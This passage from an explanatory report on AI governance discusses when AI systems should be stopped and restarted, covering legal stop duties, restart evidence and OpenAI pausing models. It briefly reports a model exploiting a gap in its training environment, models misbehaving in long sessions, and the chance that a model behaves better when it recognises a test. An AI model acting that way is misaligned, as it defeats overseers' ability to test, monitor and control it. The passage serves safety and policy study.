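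A collection of harmful incidents also leaves out dangerous systems that someone stopped before they did harm, so the true share that nobody stops could be well below 80%. It also omits needless stops, so the study cannot show whether operators stop systems too rarely overall. The study is better evidence about what was lacking once harm had begun.

### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could run again.

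The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and critical infrastructure. Perez objects that the requirement leaves hard questions open, such as who may press the button, when, and who is responsible if nobody does.

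Another part of the Act comes closer to making stopping the default, because it does not require proof of danger. A business that uses a high-risk system must suspend it, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may present a serious risk even when used as instructed. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, so these duties would not have covered OpenAI's agents in July or its training run in September.

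The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. An executive order signed in June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced models and agents but does not specify who may order a halt. The government has relied on other powers and persuasion. It used export controls against Fable 5, and later that month OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The request was based on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI complied under protest.

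The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would deal more directly with government orders to stop. A clear statute would improve on the Fable 5 order, whose legal basis the government never stated. Perez's criticism of the "kill switch" idea still applies, because the idea makes stopping sound like a matter of building the right device. In September, OpenAI had a working alarm and someone able to end the run, but still lost two and a half hours. A good law would have to require a working switch, and also specify what evidence justifies an order and how quickly the company can challenge it.

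Perez proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and emergency authority to order a halt in the infrastructure it runs on. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. The main drawback is that each new stopping point could also be used, by mistake or on purpose, to halt a system that should keep running. That would matter most for systems that hospitals or power grids depend on, which is one reason Perez also wants fallbacks that do not use AI.

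### What should allow a restart

There are two good reasons to restart a system: staff have shown that the alarm was false, or they have found the danger and reduced it enough. Staff can use the stopping threshold to judge what is enough. In the running example, an alarm raises the probability of danger to 0.9%, and continuing is right only if that probability is below 0.1%. If safe systems always pass a further test, the test must catch at least 89% of dangerous systems for a pass to justify a restart.

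Repeated tests can help too, but ruling out a rare fault takes many of them. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 tasks therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. This holds only if the tests resemble real work and the model does not behave better because it recognises them as tests.

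*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fairly careful restart. Employees were trying a model built for long tasks when it began to fail in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so the company paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored access for a limited group.

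Replaying past failures is a sensible minimum test, because a safeguard that cannot stop a known problem is unlikely to stop a new one. However, passing that test is weak evidence about problems nobody has seen. In this case, the company that wanted the model back also judged how serious the remaining failures were. A separate team or an outside evaluator could have made that judgement more convincingly.

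The September incident also raised the question of whether to repair the model or its surroundings. OpenAI was more cautious about restarting than it had been in July. It closed the gap in two independent ways, either of which would have blocked the model, and attacked its own systems again before resuming other training. But it refused to resume the model that had used the gap. That model's training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly, so there was no simple scoring error to fix. OpenAI planned a fresh run with better alignment training instead.

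A restart can also happen in stages. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its research jobs one at a time. It let some resume under new controls and kept others paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. This order makes sense if the safety work helps answer the question that caused the pause, although that work may also involve running the suspect model.

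Few AI rules cover restarts, likely in part because lawmakers writing stopping rules imagine disasters in which nobody stopped the system. Restart conditions are also harder to write because they must define how safe is safe enough, and both companies and governments may prefer to keep that decision open. Older industries have set restart conditions in general terms. A US mining inspector's order to withdraw stays in force until an inspector finds that both the danger and the conditions that caused it are gone. On an offshore platform, the person with final authority must record the decision to resume work in writing.

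An AI rule could combine these requirements by making a restart depend on a written finding about the cause, evidence that the repair works, and agreement from someone who does not gain from the restart. It should also set a date for reviewing the stop. Without one, a default to stop could keep a harmless system offline indefinitely because nobody had the time or incentive to prove the alarm false.
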